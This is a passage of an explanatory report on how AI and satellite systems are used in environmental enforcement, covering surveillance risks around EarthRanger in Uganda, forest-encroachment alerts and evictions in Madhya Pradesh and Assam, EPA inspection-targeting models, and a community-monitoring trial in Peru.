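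He also pointed to human rights training for staff and to a policy of investing 20% of park entry fees in neighbouring communities. Some residents benefit from the park. Global Conservation reports that 80 young people work as community scouts and now trust an authority they used to dislike. But while a share of entry fees may pay for a school, it does not compensate individual families for their losses. According to New Vision, officials had documented 133 families that had received no compensation for crop losses, injuries or deaths caused by elephants. Only 57 families had received money for crops, and only one for a relative's death.

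### Could the army and police reuse the data?

A 2019 law made the wildlife authority a paramilitary agency, and it shares intelligence and conducts joint operations with the army. Hangi said that soldiers in the parks are under the authority's command. Rosaleen Duffy, a professor at the University of Sheffield who studies conservation and security, doubts that the armed forces are interested only in poaching. She told the reporters that state security bodies are often interested in "literally everything" such systems record, and that conservation groups frequently lack the training to keep data secure. She fears that governments could use the data to follow civilians and suppress dissent.

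Oluka and colleagues document no case in which Ugandan soldiers or police used EarthRanger data this way. The risk is still credible, because the authority already shares intelligence with the army and has police in the same building as the screens at Murchison Falls. The risk depends partly on what the system collects, since camera images, drone footage and arrest records can reveal much more about people than an elephant's collar does. The authority has added or plans to add long-range thermal cameras and vehicle speed monitors, which would record more people who have nothing to do with poaching.

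The system's photographs are meant for uses such as prosecuting someone for killing an elephant. If one were used instead to find out who attended a political meeting, residents would have little chance of discovering it. Duffy wants binding human rights safeguards, independent oversight of everyone who provides security in parks, and a complaints procedure open to the people who live nearby.

EarthRanger's makers do not appear to have responded publicly to the investigation, and none of its three published versions includes a reply from them. The closest thing to a response is the earlier paper by Lynam and colleagues, which mentions ethical concerns about photographing people and the possibility that AI will help militarise conservation. The paper raises these concerns about camera traps and AI-assisted surveillance, but the challenges it lists for using EarthRanger in law enforcement are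 the need for a cloud service and for technical training.

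## Madhya Pradesh and Assam: satellite alerts and eviction from forest land

Officials in the Indian states of Madhya Pradesh and Assam class hundreds of thousands of hectares as encroached forest, but many of the people who live or farm there say they have a right to be there. Since April 2025, Madhya Pradesh has used an AI system to detect new fields and buildings on forest land from satellite images. Assam has evicted more than 100,000 people since 2021, and it is now testing satellite alerts and plans to add AI.

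### From satellite image to guard's visit

Madhya Pradesh has more forest and tree cover than any other Indian state, but a 2023 national survey found that it had also lost the most, about 612 square kilometres. Akshay Rathore, the officer in charge of the Guna forest division, began work on a detection system after a land dispute in late 2024 led to arson and the death of a community leader. He has an engineering degree and wrote the model largely on his own in five months, according to Indian Masterminds' *From Code to Conservation*. The state piloted it in five divisions with many reports of encroachment and tree felling: Guna, Shivpuri, Vidisha, Burhanpur and Khandwa.

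The system runs on Google Earth Engine, an online service for storing and processing satellite images. It compares images from three dates, according to ThePrint's *MP becomes first state to implement AI-based real-time forest management system*. From each image it calculates several measures of vegetation, including the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI). Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so the index compares the two:

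$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{Red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{Red}}$$

NIR and Red are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. Suppose a patch of forest reflects 45% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red. Its NDVI is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Someone then clears and ploughs it, and the bare soil reflects 30% of the near-infrared and 20% of the red, so the index falls to 0.20. When the crop comes up, the patch may reflect 45% and 8%, and the index climbs back to 0.70. A system that checks rarely could miss the drop. Rathore says that his system gets new images every two or three days, whereas the one in the state of Karnataka sends alerts every 21 days.

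The index also falls naturally in the dry season, when many trees in central India shed their leaves across whole hillsides. Rathore expects several years of data to reduce these seasonal errors. The model also uses radar, which works through cloud. This helps because people often start new fields when the monsoon arrives and clouds block ordinary satellite cameras. Some systems elsewhere add a built-up index, which rises when roofs or concrete replace plants. Officials say the Madhya Pradesh model detects construction, but they list only vegetation indices and radar as its measures.

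The software finds changes by subtracting the older image from the newer one, pixel by pixel, and joins neighbouring changed pixels into a single patch. It can detect a change as small as 10 by 10 metres. Within about two minutes, the divisional officer and the guards get an alert on their phones. A guard then goes to the patch and uploads photographs with GPS coordinates, one in each of four directions, according to Indian Masterminds' *Madhya Pradesh Becomes First State to Launch Real-Time Forest Alert System*. The divisional officer reviews the evidence and marks the alert true or false. The system stores the answer as a 1 or a 0 and uses it to retrain the model.

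Officers can also choose which kinds of change the system prioritises. In Guna, it focuses more on encroachment than on crop cultivation, while in a tiger reserve it could focus on water or grassland. Rathore counts "psychological warfare" among the benefits, because people doing something illegal know that the department is watching, although their law-abiding neighbours also know this.

### How accurate are the alerts?

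The only public accuracy figure appears to be "above 50%", from Rathore's informal tests before the pilot. If this means that just over half the alerts were correct, guards were making almost one wasted trip for every useful one. That figure would not measure how many clearings the model missed.

Rathore's target of 99% accuracy could mean very little. If 100 of 10,000 plots lost their trees in a month, a model that never sent an alert would be right about the other 9,900 and therefore 99% accurate. The share of alerts that are correct and the share of real clearings that lead to an alert would be more informative. The state planned to extend the system to all its forests from 7 June, but it does not appear to have published either figure.

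### When a correct alert is wrong in law

Each of these events could lead to a correct alert, but only the first is clearly illegal.

| What happened | Change in the image | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer cuts down forest and sows a crop | Trees to bare soil | Illegal, because nobody was occupying the land in 2005 |
| A family ploughs an old field that it had left fallow | Scrub to bare soil | Officials may not evict the family while its claim is pending |
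| A household ploughs a plot that the forest department assigned to it | Weeds to bare soil | The department itself authorised the farming |
| A company clears forest for an approved mine | Trees to bare soil | Lawful |

The technology is easiest to justify when it detects newly cleared forest. Because of the Forest Rights Act's 2005 cut-off, someone who cuts down mature forest today generally cannot claim the new field. If the system sent alerts only about such clearings, it would seldom conflict with the Act.

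Old fields are harder to judge because the software compares recent images, while the Act requires officials to establish who was using the land two decades ago. In many cases they have not done so. *20 years since Forest Rights Act* (Nitnaware, 2026) reports that Madhya Pradesh had received 766,340 individual claims by June 2026 and issued 260,707 titles, about one for every three claims. Campaigners at a public hearing in Bhopal that November said officials had reviewed rejected claims through the state's Van Mitra app and rejected nearly half of them again. If so, many of the original rejections may have been wrong. The campaigners also alleged that some people with titles had received eviction notices.

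Madhya Pradesh also has 925 "forest villages", more than any other state. The colonial forest department created such villages for their labour, giving residents plots to farm in return for cheap or unpaid work. *Never-ending injustice* (Hindustan Times, 2023), by Sharachchandra Lele and Venkat Ramanujam of the research institute ATREE, describes ten forest villages in Dindori district, which is outside the pilot. Titles there covered only 11% to 61% of the land that people farmed or lived on. Some households with 1.5 hectares had titles to a third of it or less. The recognised and rejected plots were scattered at random across one continuous area of old farmland, so an officer who used titles to decide what was legal could treat one end of a field as a farm and the other as encroachment.

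Lele and Ramanujam also show that satellite images can help residents. Working with local people, their team mapped every plot in two of the villages and compared the maps with images from 2005, which helped families document how long they had farmed there. The village assemblies approved the claims, but officials were reluctant to accept them because the state wanted everything to go through its app.

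Some clearing is lawful because the government has approved it, though an approved mine removes trees just as an illegal field does. *MP Tops India In Forest Diversion* (Khatri, 2026) reports that the government approved the use of 38,552 hectares of Madhya Pradesh's forest for mining, irrigation and other purposes between 2014 and 2024.

Even the total area of encroachment is uncertain. The Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026) gives 702,167 hectares for 2025 in a report on police training for forest staff, while *MP Forest Encroachment* (Raikwar, 2026) cites forest department data showing about 637,000. The articles appeared within days of each other and may use different dates or definitions, but the gap of 65,000 hectares is larger than all the forest the government approved for other uses in those ten years.

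Officials have already used satellite images to defend demolitions. In October 2026 the forest department destroyed houses and farmland belonging to tribal residents of Kosmi, a village outside the pilot divisions. More than 5,000 people set out to march to the state capital. At a meeting with the chief minister, officials presented Google imagery as evidence of encroachment and said that residents had uprooted teak saplings to farm the land and had permanent houses elsewhere. Images could support the claim about the saplings but could not show who had rights to the land. The demolitions stopped temporarily after a union minister intervened, according to Free Press Journal's *5k Tribal People March To Bhopal Against House Raze* (2026). Families without a minister to intervene for them would need a legal check before demolition.

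*The Panopticon Forest* (Sahdev, 2026), an opinion piece about forest surveillance in India, complains that "the drone doesn't know about the Forest Rights Act". The image doesn't show legal rights, but a forest department could add titles, pending claims and forest village boundaries to its map and have the software mark any alert that falls inside them. The features Madhya Pradesh's officials have described include dates, vegetation measures and radar data, but not the status of claims.

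### Whose answers train the model

Rathore says in Indian Masterminds' *Madhya Pradesh Becomes First State to Use AI for Real-Time Forest Monitoring* that feedback from the field makes the model more accurate and reduces false positives. Whether it does depends on what officers mean when they mark an alert "true". If they mean that trees have disappeared, a guard and a farmer would usually agree. But the system also covers encroachment, where marking an alert "true" can involve a judgement about the law.

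Suppose guards check 100 alerts and find newly worked ground at 60 of them, including 25 plots with pending claims. If the officer marks all 60 true, the model will learn to flag more plots like those 25. If he marks the 25 false, it may learn to ignore similar-looking plots that people have cleared illegally. Both problems arise because a single 1 or 0 records both whether the ground was newly worked and whether the work was legal. The officer could record these separately and get the legal answer from the village assembly or the rights committees.

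The forest department supplies all the feedback, although it is a party to the land disputes. The published descriptions include no way for farmers to contest a label. In Guna, the officer who reviewed the alerts had also designed the model. This doesn't suggest bad faith, but a rising accuracy score could partly mean that the model was getting better at predicting what the department would say. The score would also leave out clearings that the model missed, because guards visit the places it flags. PAWS has a similar problem with cells that nobody patrols.

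The feedback does make guards more accountable. Their photographs show whether they went to the site, so a guard would find it harder to ignore a clearing out of fear or laziness, or for a bribe.

### What Assam has and what it has announced

The Sentinel's *Assam CM Urges Forest Officials to Tackle Encroachment Early* (2026), published in October, reports that Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, told the forest department to develop an alert system using AI or satellite images. A headline in the article credits him with launching an AI-based monitoring system, but the government launched an online portal for transferring forest employees.

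By December the department was testing a satellite system at a mapping centre in Guwahati, the state's largest city. The system generates alerts automatically, and forest staff visit the sites and upload photographs. Jayanta Mallabaruah, the forest minister, said AI would be added later. He also said the system had produced more than 8,000 alerts, of which staff had "addressed" 339, or about 4%, according to webindia123's *Assam Forest Department deploys satellite system to check forest encroachment, tree felling*. It is unclear whether "addressed" means that someone visited the site, dismissed the alert or removed the people there. AI might reduce the number of useless alerts, but it would not provide staff to handle the rest.

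### Who lost their homes in Assam

In *Homes to Rubble*, Khan and Vaillant (2026) investigated the evictions for the news organisation The New Humanitarian. They counted at least 33 operations between May 2021 and early 2026, which displaced 20,387 families, or more than 100,000 people, according to *Assam Eviction Drives* (2026). Not all of these people lived on forest land. In June and July 2025, the authorities evicted more than 3,300 families from forest, grazing and other government land, according to a civil rights team cited in Madhyamam's *Report shows Assam evictions against law, targeted at a community*.

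The evictions continued after the state election in April 2026. Over two days that October, the authorities evicted more than 1,100 families from forest land in the districts of Nagaon, Hojai and Golaghat. *Over 1,100 families evicted from Assam forest land in two-day drive* (Firoz, 2026) reports that most were Bengali-speaking Muslims, and that residents said bulldozers had also demolished more than ten mosques. Many residents denied being encroachers and said their settlements were decades old. The Sentinel's *Assam Eviction Drive* (2026) reports that the families received no immediate rehabilitation.

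Eviction can also leave people without a livelihood. Outlook India's *From Home to Tin Shelters* describes at least 150 evicted families living in tin huts and sharing one hand pump. One man said they could no longer grow vegetables and that the nearby school had been destroyed. At Andherijuli, an eviction took place shortly before the election. Many of those who lost their homes there identified as indigenous Muslims and traced their displacement to the shifting course of the Brahmaputra river, according to Outlook India's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026).

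The government says it is protecting forests, and Sarma has argued that nothing would survive without them. But when speaking about an earlier political campaign and the next one, he also said, "This time, we will break the very backbone of the Bengali Muslims." The translated remark comes from a television report carried by OPB, an American public broadcaster. It is a good reason to doubt that protecting forests is the government's only aim, though it does not prove that any particular eviction was unlawful or that the forests don't need protection. An alert system would serve any other aims just as well.

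There is no sign that satellite alerts led to these evictions. The state's system was still in testing two months after the October operation, and officials had little need for AI to find settlements with houses, schools and mosques.

### The court rulings and the promise of protection

Some residents of Assam's reserved forests took the state to court after receiving eviction notices that gave them seven days to leave. They said they had lived there for more than seventy years, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Abdul Khalek & Others Vs. The State Of Assam & Others* (2026). The state maintained that the land had been reserved forest since 1887 or 1888, as summarised in the judgment text on Supreme Court Cases.

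On 10 February 2026, the Supreme Court accepted a procedure that Assam had proposed. A committee of forest and revenue officials examines each case, and occupants can produce documents. If the committee finds they have no right to the land, it must explain why in a written order, and they then have 15 days to leave. If the land is outside the forest, the case goes to the revenue department, according to Rediff's *Supreme Court Clears Assam's Encroachment Drive* (2026). Verdictum, a legal news site, reports that people in the official register of forest villages and those with rights under the Forest Rights Act do not count as unauthorised occupants.

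This is a real improvement on seven days' notice, but officials still make the decision, and some of them represent the department that wants the land back. The process under the Forest Rights Act, by contrast, starts with the village assembly. India Today NE's *SC allows Assam to form panel to identify illegal occupants* reports that Sarma took the ruling as confirmation that the state may evict people from forests.

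The procedure matters because some occupants hold documents issued by the state. In a later case, 133 people in the Lutumai forest held settlement certificates from 1974. The Gauhati High Court, Assam's highest court, left the decision to the committee and told officials to change nothing on the ground until the committee had issued a reasoned order. Lutumai was one of the forests in the Supreme Court case, according to *Supreme Court Approves Assam Govt Mechanism To Evict Encroachers From Forest Lands* (Bakshi, 2026). It appears to be the same forest as Lutumari, which the authorities partly cleared in October 2026.

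By then the High Court had ordered the families to vacate, according to Outlook India's *Over 1,100 Families Evicted In Assam* (2026). The Sentinel's *Assam* (2026) reports that the day before the bulldozers arrived in one of the forests, officials used loudspeakers to tell people to leave. This may have been a final reminder after proper notice, but it is not clear whether every family had first received a hearing and a reasoned order.

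In December 2026, Mallabaruah promised that Scheduled Tribe families and traditional forest dwellers would not be evicted once verified as eligible under the Forest Rights Act. *Assam Govt Intensifies Drive To Reclaim Over 3 Lakh Hectares* (Lahkar, 2026) reports that they could use their land but not sell it. The state had already issued eviction notices for another 6,000 hectares. The promise can protect these families only if verification comes before eviction, as the Act requires.

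The promise may not help many of the people the state has been evicting. Under the Act's 75-year rule, families outside the Scheduled Tribes must prove that they have lived in the forest since 1930. A family that arrived in the mid-1950s could truthfully say it had been there for seventy years and still not qualify. A certificate from 1974 would not prove residence since 1930, although it might support a different legal claim.

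### Would early detection avoid bulldozers?

Sarma says that if officials detect encroachment at the start, they won't need large eviction drives with bulldozers later. He complained that forest officers often went to the police only after encroachment had spread over a large area. The argument makes sense for new clearings. A guard who meets a family in its first week on a plot can ask it to leave before it has built a house, planted a crop or found a school for its children, whereas the same family would lose nearly everything if it were evicted after thirty years.

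But most of the people facing eviction already live on the land. In November 2026 Sarma said that the state had cleared more than 18,000 hectares in five years and that more than 316,000 remained encroached. At that pace, clearing the rest would take almost 90 years. Early detection could stop the encroached area from growing, but it comes too late for existing settlements. For these, Sarma wants a database of encroached land, which could also help officials plan more evictions.

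Someone also has to respond to alerts quickly and check a family's rights before evicting them. If about 4% of alerts were addressed, Assam would still find many new settlements late. If guards went straight from an alert to demolition, they would replace a few large evictions with many small ones, which attract less attention and may leave families less time to find a lawyer. A visit, a notice and a hearing would be slower but could avoid both.

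The family also needs somewhere else to go, as events in Khandwa, one of the five pilot divisions in Madhya Pradesh, show. The forest department already knew about the land there. It had cleared nearly 500 acres (about 200 hectares) and dug trenches to keep people out, but people allegedly reoccupied about 200 acres. In June 2026 a crowd of around 400 allegedly attacked a forest team that was trying to stop new cultivation, and injured eight guards. The next day the authorities sent in more than 600 personnel and 30 excavators, according to Prokerala's *After attack on forest team, MP govt launches drive in Khandwa* (2026).

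This suggests that detection alone is not enough, but it does not test the alert system, because the report does not mention alerts and people may have occupied much of the land before the pilot began. Nai Dunia reports that encroachment in Madhya Pradesh has grown year after year, but the recorded area could also grow because detection has improved.

No study appears to have tested whether satellite alerts reduce evictions. Madhya Pradesh could compare the five pilot divisions with similar ones that got the system later, measuring forest clearing and home demolitions before and after the alerts began. It would need both measures because clearing could fall while demolitions rose, in which case the system would be protecting trees without delivering the fewer bulldozers that Sarma promised.

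## US water pollution inspections: how the choice of target changes who is protected

The Clean Water Act, the main US federal law on water pollution, requires factories, sewage works and other facilities to hold a permit before they discharge waste into rivers and lakes. Inspectors monitor these facilities, and people who live downstream suffer if inspectors miss a violation. These residents have reason to fear that no official will come, unlike the herders and farmers in the earlier cases, who have reason to fear that an alert will bring officials to their door.

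Regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year, according to Stanford News (2018). In *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) estimated that 60% to 75% of facilities break the rules each year, based on the facilities' own reports. In 2018, Hino, Benami and Brooks estimated that using a model to choose which facilities to inspect could double the number of violations detected without extra inspections, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Benami and colleagues then examined which communities such a model would protect.

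### From monthly reports to a ranking

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance", its category for the most serious violations, between 2019 and 2022. It asked university researchers whether machine learning could help. Benami and colleagues built models of the kind the agency might use and simulated which facilities the models would select, but no inspector acted on the results.

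A permit limits how much of each pollutant a facility may discharge. The facility tests its own wastewater, usually every month, and sends the results to the regulator. The researchers had more than 270 million of these records. For each pollutant at each facility, they forecast the next quarter's discharge from earlier readings. They combined the forecasts with two years of compliance history and details such as the facility's industry and type of permit, for 27 inputs in all. They then scored each of about 40,600 permits for October to December 2019 using a random forest, which combined the predictions of 500 decision trees.

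An agency would work down such a ranking, sending reminders to some facilities and inspectors to others, ideally before a violation occurs. Given one facility in serious violation and one that was not, the model ranked the violator higher about 93% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for PAWS. But its task was easier because factories, unlike hunters, report on themselves every month. A facility that was in serious violation last quarter and has not fixed the problem also automatically remains in violation, so some of the model's accuracy comes from identifying offenders the agency already knows about.

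### Counting violators or measuring pollution

EPA wanted to reduce the rate of serious violation, so the obvious choice was to predict whether or not a facility would be in serious violation. Roughly, a facility is in serious violation if its readings for one pollutant exceed the limit four times in six months by any amount, or twice by a wide margin. The margin is 40% for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen and 20% for toxic ones such as most metals.

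The alternative was to predict how far a facility would exceed its limits. Benami and colleagues added up the excesses like this:

$$E = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{40} + \sum_j \frac{p_j}{20}$$

Here *p_i* is the percentage by which a reading for a conventional pollutant exceeds the limit, and *p_j* is the same percentage for a toxic pollutant. Suppose one plant exceeds its nitrogen limit by 45% twice in a quarter, and another does so by 450% twice. The yes-or-no target treats them as equal because both are serious violators, but their values of *E* are 2.25 and 22.5.

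Real excesses are about this uneven. Among facilities with individual permits that were in serious violation and reported nitrogen, the half with the smallest excesses accounted for only 1.8% of the total excess, measured as the percentage over the limit. If EPA had brought only that half into compliance, it would have halved the number of serious violators in the group but left almost all of the excess. It could also have improved its rate without reducing pollution, because more than half of the programme's serious violations were failures to submit a report.

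Benami and colleagues had each model select 1,392 facilities, and about half of the selections were the same. Where the selections differed, the model that predicted the size of the excess tended to select facilities in denser areas with more minority residents. Across all its selections, minorities made up an average of 19% of the local population, compared with 16.7% for the yes-or-no model, and average population density was nearly 700 people per square mile, compared with about 400. Household income did not differ significantly between the two models' selections.

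Only 87% of the facilities selected by predicting size were in serious violation, compared with 97% for the yes-or-no model, though their average excess was much larger (210% against 116%). An inspector whose manager counts violations would prefer the yes-or-no ranking. There is also a reasonable argument for that ranking, since a plant barely over its limit may be cheaper to fix and rural white residents also need clean water.

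Neither target measures harm directly. A plant that discharges 150 units against a limit of 100 is 50% over, and so is one that discharges 1,500 against a limit of 1,000, although the second plant's excess is ten times as large. The damage from the excess depends on the pollutant, the river and how many people use the water.

### Facilities left outside the programme

EPA's initiative covered individual permits, each written for one facility. It left out general permits, which apply the same terms to many similar dischargers, because states did not yet have to send those facilities' reports to EPA. Yet a plant's permit type often depends more on its state than on the plant itself. About 42% of sewage treatment plants had general permits, and their discharge limits were broadly similar to those of plants with individual permits.

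The table compares the average minority share of the population near each group of facilities. The figure for all included facilities is a weighted average of the two rows above it.

| Group of facilities | Number | Average minority share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out: general permits | 37,804 | 24% |
| Included: large facilities | 3,619 | 30% |
| Included: small facilities | 24,682 | 17% |
| Included: all | 28,301 | 18.7% |
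| Selected by likelihood of a serious violation | 1,392 | 16.7% |
| Selected by predicted size of excess | 1,392 | 19% |

Benami and colleagues do not say whether the programme's scope or the choice of target mattered more, but a rough comparison of their figures suggests that scope had the somewhat larger effect. Adding the general permits would have raised the average minority share among eligible facilities by 3 percentage points, from 18.7% to 21.7%. Changing the target raised that share among selected facilities by 2.3 points.

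The ranking is uncertain. With perfect knowledge of future violations instead of a model's predictions, changing the target would have made a difference of about 4 points. The scope figure also covers facilities that EPA could have chosen, many of which would not have ranked near the top of a list. Only about 3% of general permits had serious discharge violations on record, compared with 10.5% of individual permits, partly because so many general permit holders had not reported. Still, a better model can correct a poor choice of target only among the facilities it is set up to rank, so it would not help people living near the other 37,804.

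Legal thresholds can narrow the scope further, as Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues found in Wisconsin (*Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, 2025). They built a model that detects manure on winter fields in satellite images. Manure spread on frozen ground can wash into streams and wells. In February and March 2023, the state's Department of Natural Resources and the Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group, tried the model separately. The center's volunteers drove about 4,300 miles to check the model's detections.

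Both organisations confirmed detections at similar rates but disagreed about how useful the model was. The department wanted clear violations, but 82% of the spreading it confirmed was not covered by the rules, for instance because the farm was too small or had spread the manure just before the ban began on 1 February. The advocacy group was more enthusiastic about the model because it wanted to record pollution whether or not it was legal. Correct detections in Wisconsin often led officials to pollution they could do nothing about, while a correct satellite alert in Madhya Pradesh may lead officials to a farmer who has broken no law.

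### When the data depend on who reports

Water pollution records come from the polluters. Where a number was missing, Benami and colleagues entered zero, assuming the facility had discharged nothing detectable. That assumption is often reasonable, but it could make a plant that has stopped testing look clean.

Victims' reports have gaps too. Some companies that sell crime prediction software answer complaints about biased arrest records by saying they use victims' reports instead. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested what happens when victims in some districts report less often than in others. They took survey figures from 19 districts of Bogotá, Colombia, where the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% by district. They simulated six years of crime, so they knew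 where every crime had occurred, and trained a model only on the reported ones. Each day, the model picked the 50 square kilometres with the highest predicted crime.

In the district of Usaquén, 180 of every 1,000 residents had been victims of crime within six months, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of them had reported it, which comes to about 23 reports. Kennedy had 130 victims per 1,000 residents but about 36 reports, because 28% of victims went to the police. The model predicted only 20.4% as many hotspots as it should have in Usaquén, and 126.1% as many in Kennedy. If police followed these predictions, Usaquén would get too little protection and Kennedy too many patrols.

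Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hotspots in each district closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong squares, because reporting rates can also vary from street to street. Correcting for that would take separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. The crimes were simulated, so the study shows how the bias works but doesn't measure its size in any real police system. The American research that Akpinar and colleagues review finds no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting rate.

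Environmental complaints can also mislead inspectors. *Spatial Analysis of Citizens' Environmental Complaints in China* (Ji, Tong and colleagues, 2021) covers 5,796 complaints that people made to the national environment ministry between 2013 and 2017. Local regulators verified about 76% of them. The other 24% took up inspectors' time without confirming a violation, though some may have been true. Regulators confirmed 56% of complaints about water, compared with 98% of those about illegal production, perhaps because a factory can stop a discharge before an inspector arrives but cannot hide its buildings.

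Ji and colleagues found more complaints in cities with lower income per head, but they cite a study of China in the early 1990s that found more where people were richer and better educated. Wider internet access may explain part of the change. Because the pattern varies, a regulator cannot apply one fixed correction for wealth. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting (2026)* suggests looking for areas whose reporting profiles differ from those of otherwise similar areas. Officials can use this comparison to choose where to check the records, but not to work out how many crimes are missing from them.

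### Screening incidents with a language model

*Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, November 2026) proposes a screening system that combines complaints with other evidence. The case study is two coke plants at the Tata Steel works in IJmuiden, the Netherlands, which reported 707 unusual incidents to the regulator in 2025. For each incident, the software estimates where the wind carried the emission, then looks up air monitors in that path and complaints that residents there made around the same time. It also retrieves permit conditions that seem relevant, and a language model writes a report citing them. A summary for the whole period recommends whether to open a formal investigation.

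Jurkevicius and Hsu tested the reports on 74 incidents from March 2025. The two plants' permit conditions use similar wording, and one early version cited a condition for the wrong plant in 58.1% of its reports. They then labelled the conditions by plant and moved those for the wrong plant to the bottom of the list, which cut the rate to zero. Because they used the same labels to measure the errors, this result shows that the sorting worked but doesn't establish that the reports cited the right conditions. A second language model judged that the evidence or the permit text supported about 83% of the reports' claims.

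Removing residents' complaints from the evidence made no measurable difference to the reports. Yet the complaints did contain information, because pollution readings tended to be higher for incidents with matching complaints. Jurkevicius and Hsu think the model didn't use them because the permits don't specify how much weight a complaint should get. Removing the air quality data changed the recommendation for the month from "inconclusive" to "yes" in two of three runs, although there was less evidence of pollution.

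No public record shows which incidents the regulator's inspectors thought worth investigating, so the study could not compare the system's recommendations with their judgments. A stronger language model might cite permits more accurately, but the regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give residents' complaints.

### Federal use in 2026

EPA uses a model to choose inspections for hazardous waste rather than water pollution. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reviewed the agency's list of AI uses in April. It found only one deployed use that the agency classes as high-impact, a model that ranks large producers of hazardous waste for inspection.

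Researchers tested a hazardous waste model in the field against EPA's own choices, which has not been done for most systems of this kind. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports that inspections chosen by the model found severe violations 79% more often. The University of Chicago's E&E Lab, which developed the model, puts the gain at 82% and says that EPA then adopted it nationwide. The test was necessary because the training data covered only about 2% of sites, and nobody knew whether the model would work on the rest. Finding violations in more inspections helps a regulator short of inspectors, but it does not show how much less waste escaped or who benefited.

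Inspectors are scarce. EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of the 6,827 largest hazardous waste producers between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661 (85%) of the sites they inspected, according to SEJ's *Watchdog*, which cites the agency's inspector general. A model that predicted "any violation" would barely narrow the list of sites to inspect, so the agency has to decide which violations matter most.

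The E&E Lab is also developing models for the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed randomised trial that would give inspectors air pollution predictions in stages and study how they use them. There appears to be no public sign that EPA has deployed a model to choose Clean Water Act inspections. States run most of the Act's permit system, and *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection* (2026), by ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies, describes their use of AI as at an early stage.

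According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA stresses that its staff make the final enforcement decisions. The firm asks what opportunity companies will have to understand and reproduce a model's output. Residents near a factory that the model ranks low have at least as much reason to ask the same question for themselves, because they may never learn that the ranking kept inspectors away.

### How far the comparison with parks and forests goes

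Benami and colleagues compared two models that had the same inputs and method but different targets, so the choice of target alone shifted attention between communities. The same applies to other kinds of environmental enforcement. A forest department that predicts the number of offences would probably send patrols to different places from one that predicts damage to wildlife, even if both models were accurate. The scope of the search also matters in forests, since a search for encroachment leaves out approved mines.

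The size of the effect does not apply elsewhere, because it depends on where American factories are and who lives near them. Most parks also could not repeat the calculation, because factories have numerical limits and report their discharges every month, whereas no one has a comparable record of how much each hunter or herder takes from a forest.

The biggest difference is how an official's visit affects residents. Benami and colleagues could treat more inspections in minority neighbourhoods as a benefit, since the inspector goes to the factory and the neighbours get cleaner water. More patrols near a village at Similipal might protect its residents from armed gangs, but they might also bring house raids. Equal shares are a sensible goal for EPA inspections, but not necessarily for forest patrols, which could help or harm the people who receive them.

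Forest residents can also suffer from too little enforcement. A village may want officials to stop outsiders from cutting its trees but leave its own firewood gatherers alone. A ranking of places cannot reflect that preference, because the loggers and the gatherers may use the same square kilometre.

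## Peru and five other countries: trials of community monitoring

If satellite alerts go to the people who live in a forest instead of to officials, residents can decide whether a new clearing is a neighbour's garden or the work of illegal loggers. This is a form of participatory monitoring, in which local people collect the data and sometimes also decide what to monitor and how to respond. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) tested this use of alerts in a randomised trial in Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, reported in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*. A randomised trial gives much better evidence of cause and effect than arrest totals or conviction rates.

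### From the satellite to the village

The communities lie along the Napo and Amazon rivers in Loreto, in northern Peru. They average about 490 people and 6,500 hectares. Loggers, coca growers and settlers from the highlands clear parts of their forest. Community leaders told the researchers that individual families often make deals with these outsiders without telling their neighbours.

Peru's constitution recognises Indigenous communities' collective rights to land they have traditionally held. Of the 76 communities in the trial, 60 had titles and the other 16 were in the process of getting them, so an alert usually went to the owners of the land. In Madhya Pradesh, alerts go to a forest department that may be in dispute with the farmer over rights to the field.

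Geobosques, a Peruvian government platform, was already producing alerts by comparing satellite images, much as the Madhya Pradesh system does. Each pixel in the images covers 30 by 30 metres. The alerts seldom reached remote communities in time to help them. Rainforest Foundation US, a nonprofit, designed a programme to deliver the alerts and ran it with local Indigenous federations.

Each community chose three of its members as monitors. The programme trained them to use a mapping app on a smartphone, sent them alerts every month and paid them to patrol. Global Forest Watch's *Supplied with Tech, Indigenous Forest Monitors Curb Deforestation* (2021) describes a monitor in the community of Vista Hermosa looking at a map on her phone that outlines her community's territory and shows the alerts as pink pixels. She and her fellow monitors walk to the marked spot, photograph the stumps and report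 back to the community.

The community then decided whether to confront the intruders, deal with a member who had let them in, or call the state authorities. The monitors were paid for patrolling once a month, regardless of what they found, so unlike a forest guard whose department rewards arrests, they gained nothing by accusing someone.

### Assigning communities by lot

Federation leaders, the nonprofit and a researcher chose the 76 communities from 122 eligible ones, considering interest, logistics and safety. They grouped similar communities together, then drew lots in front of all the federation leaders to assign 39 communities to the programme and 37 to a control group.

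Three of the 39 communities never started the programme. One was heavily invested in logging and not interested, and staff could not safely reach the other two because of illegal activity nearby. Slough and colleagues still counted all three in the programme group. Leaving them out would have made the comparison unfair, because the control group presumably contained similar communities that nobody could identify and remove.

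### The effect on the forest

The table shows how much less forest the average community in the programme lost than the average control community. Each 95% interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Period and group | Estimated forest saved per community | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year, all communities | 8.4 hectares | 19.4 saved to 2.6 lost |
| Second year, all communities | 3.3 hectares | 13.6 saved to 7.0 lost |
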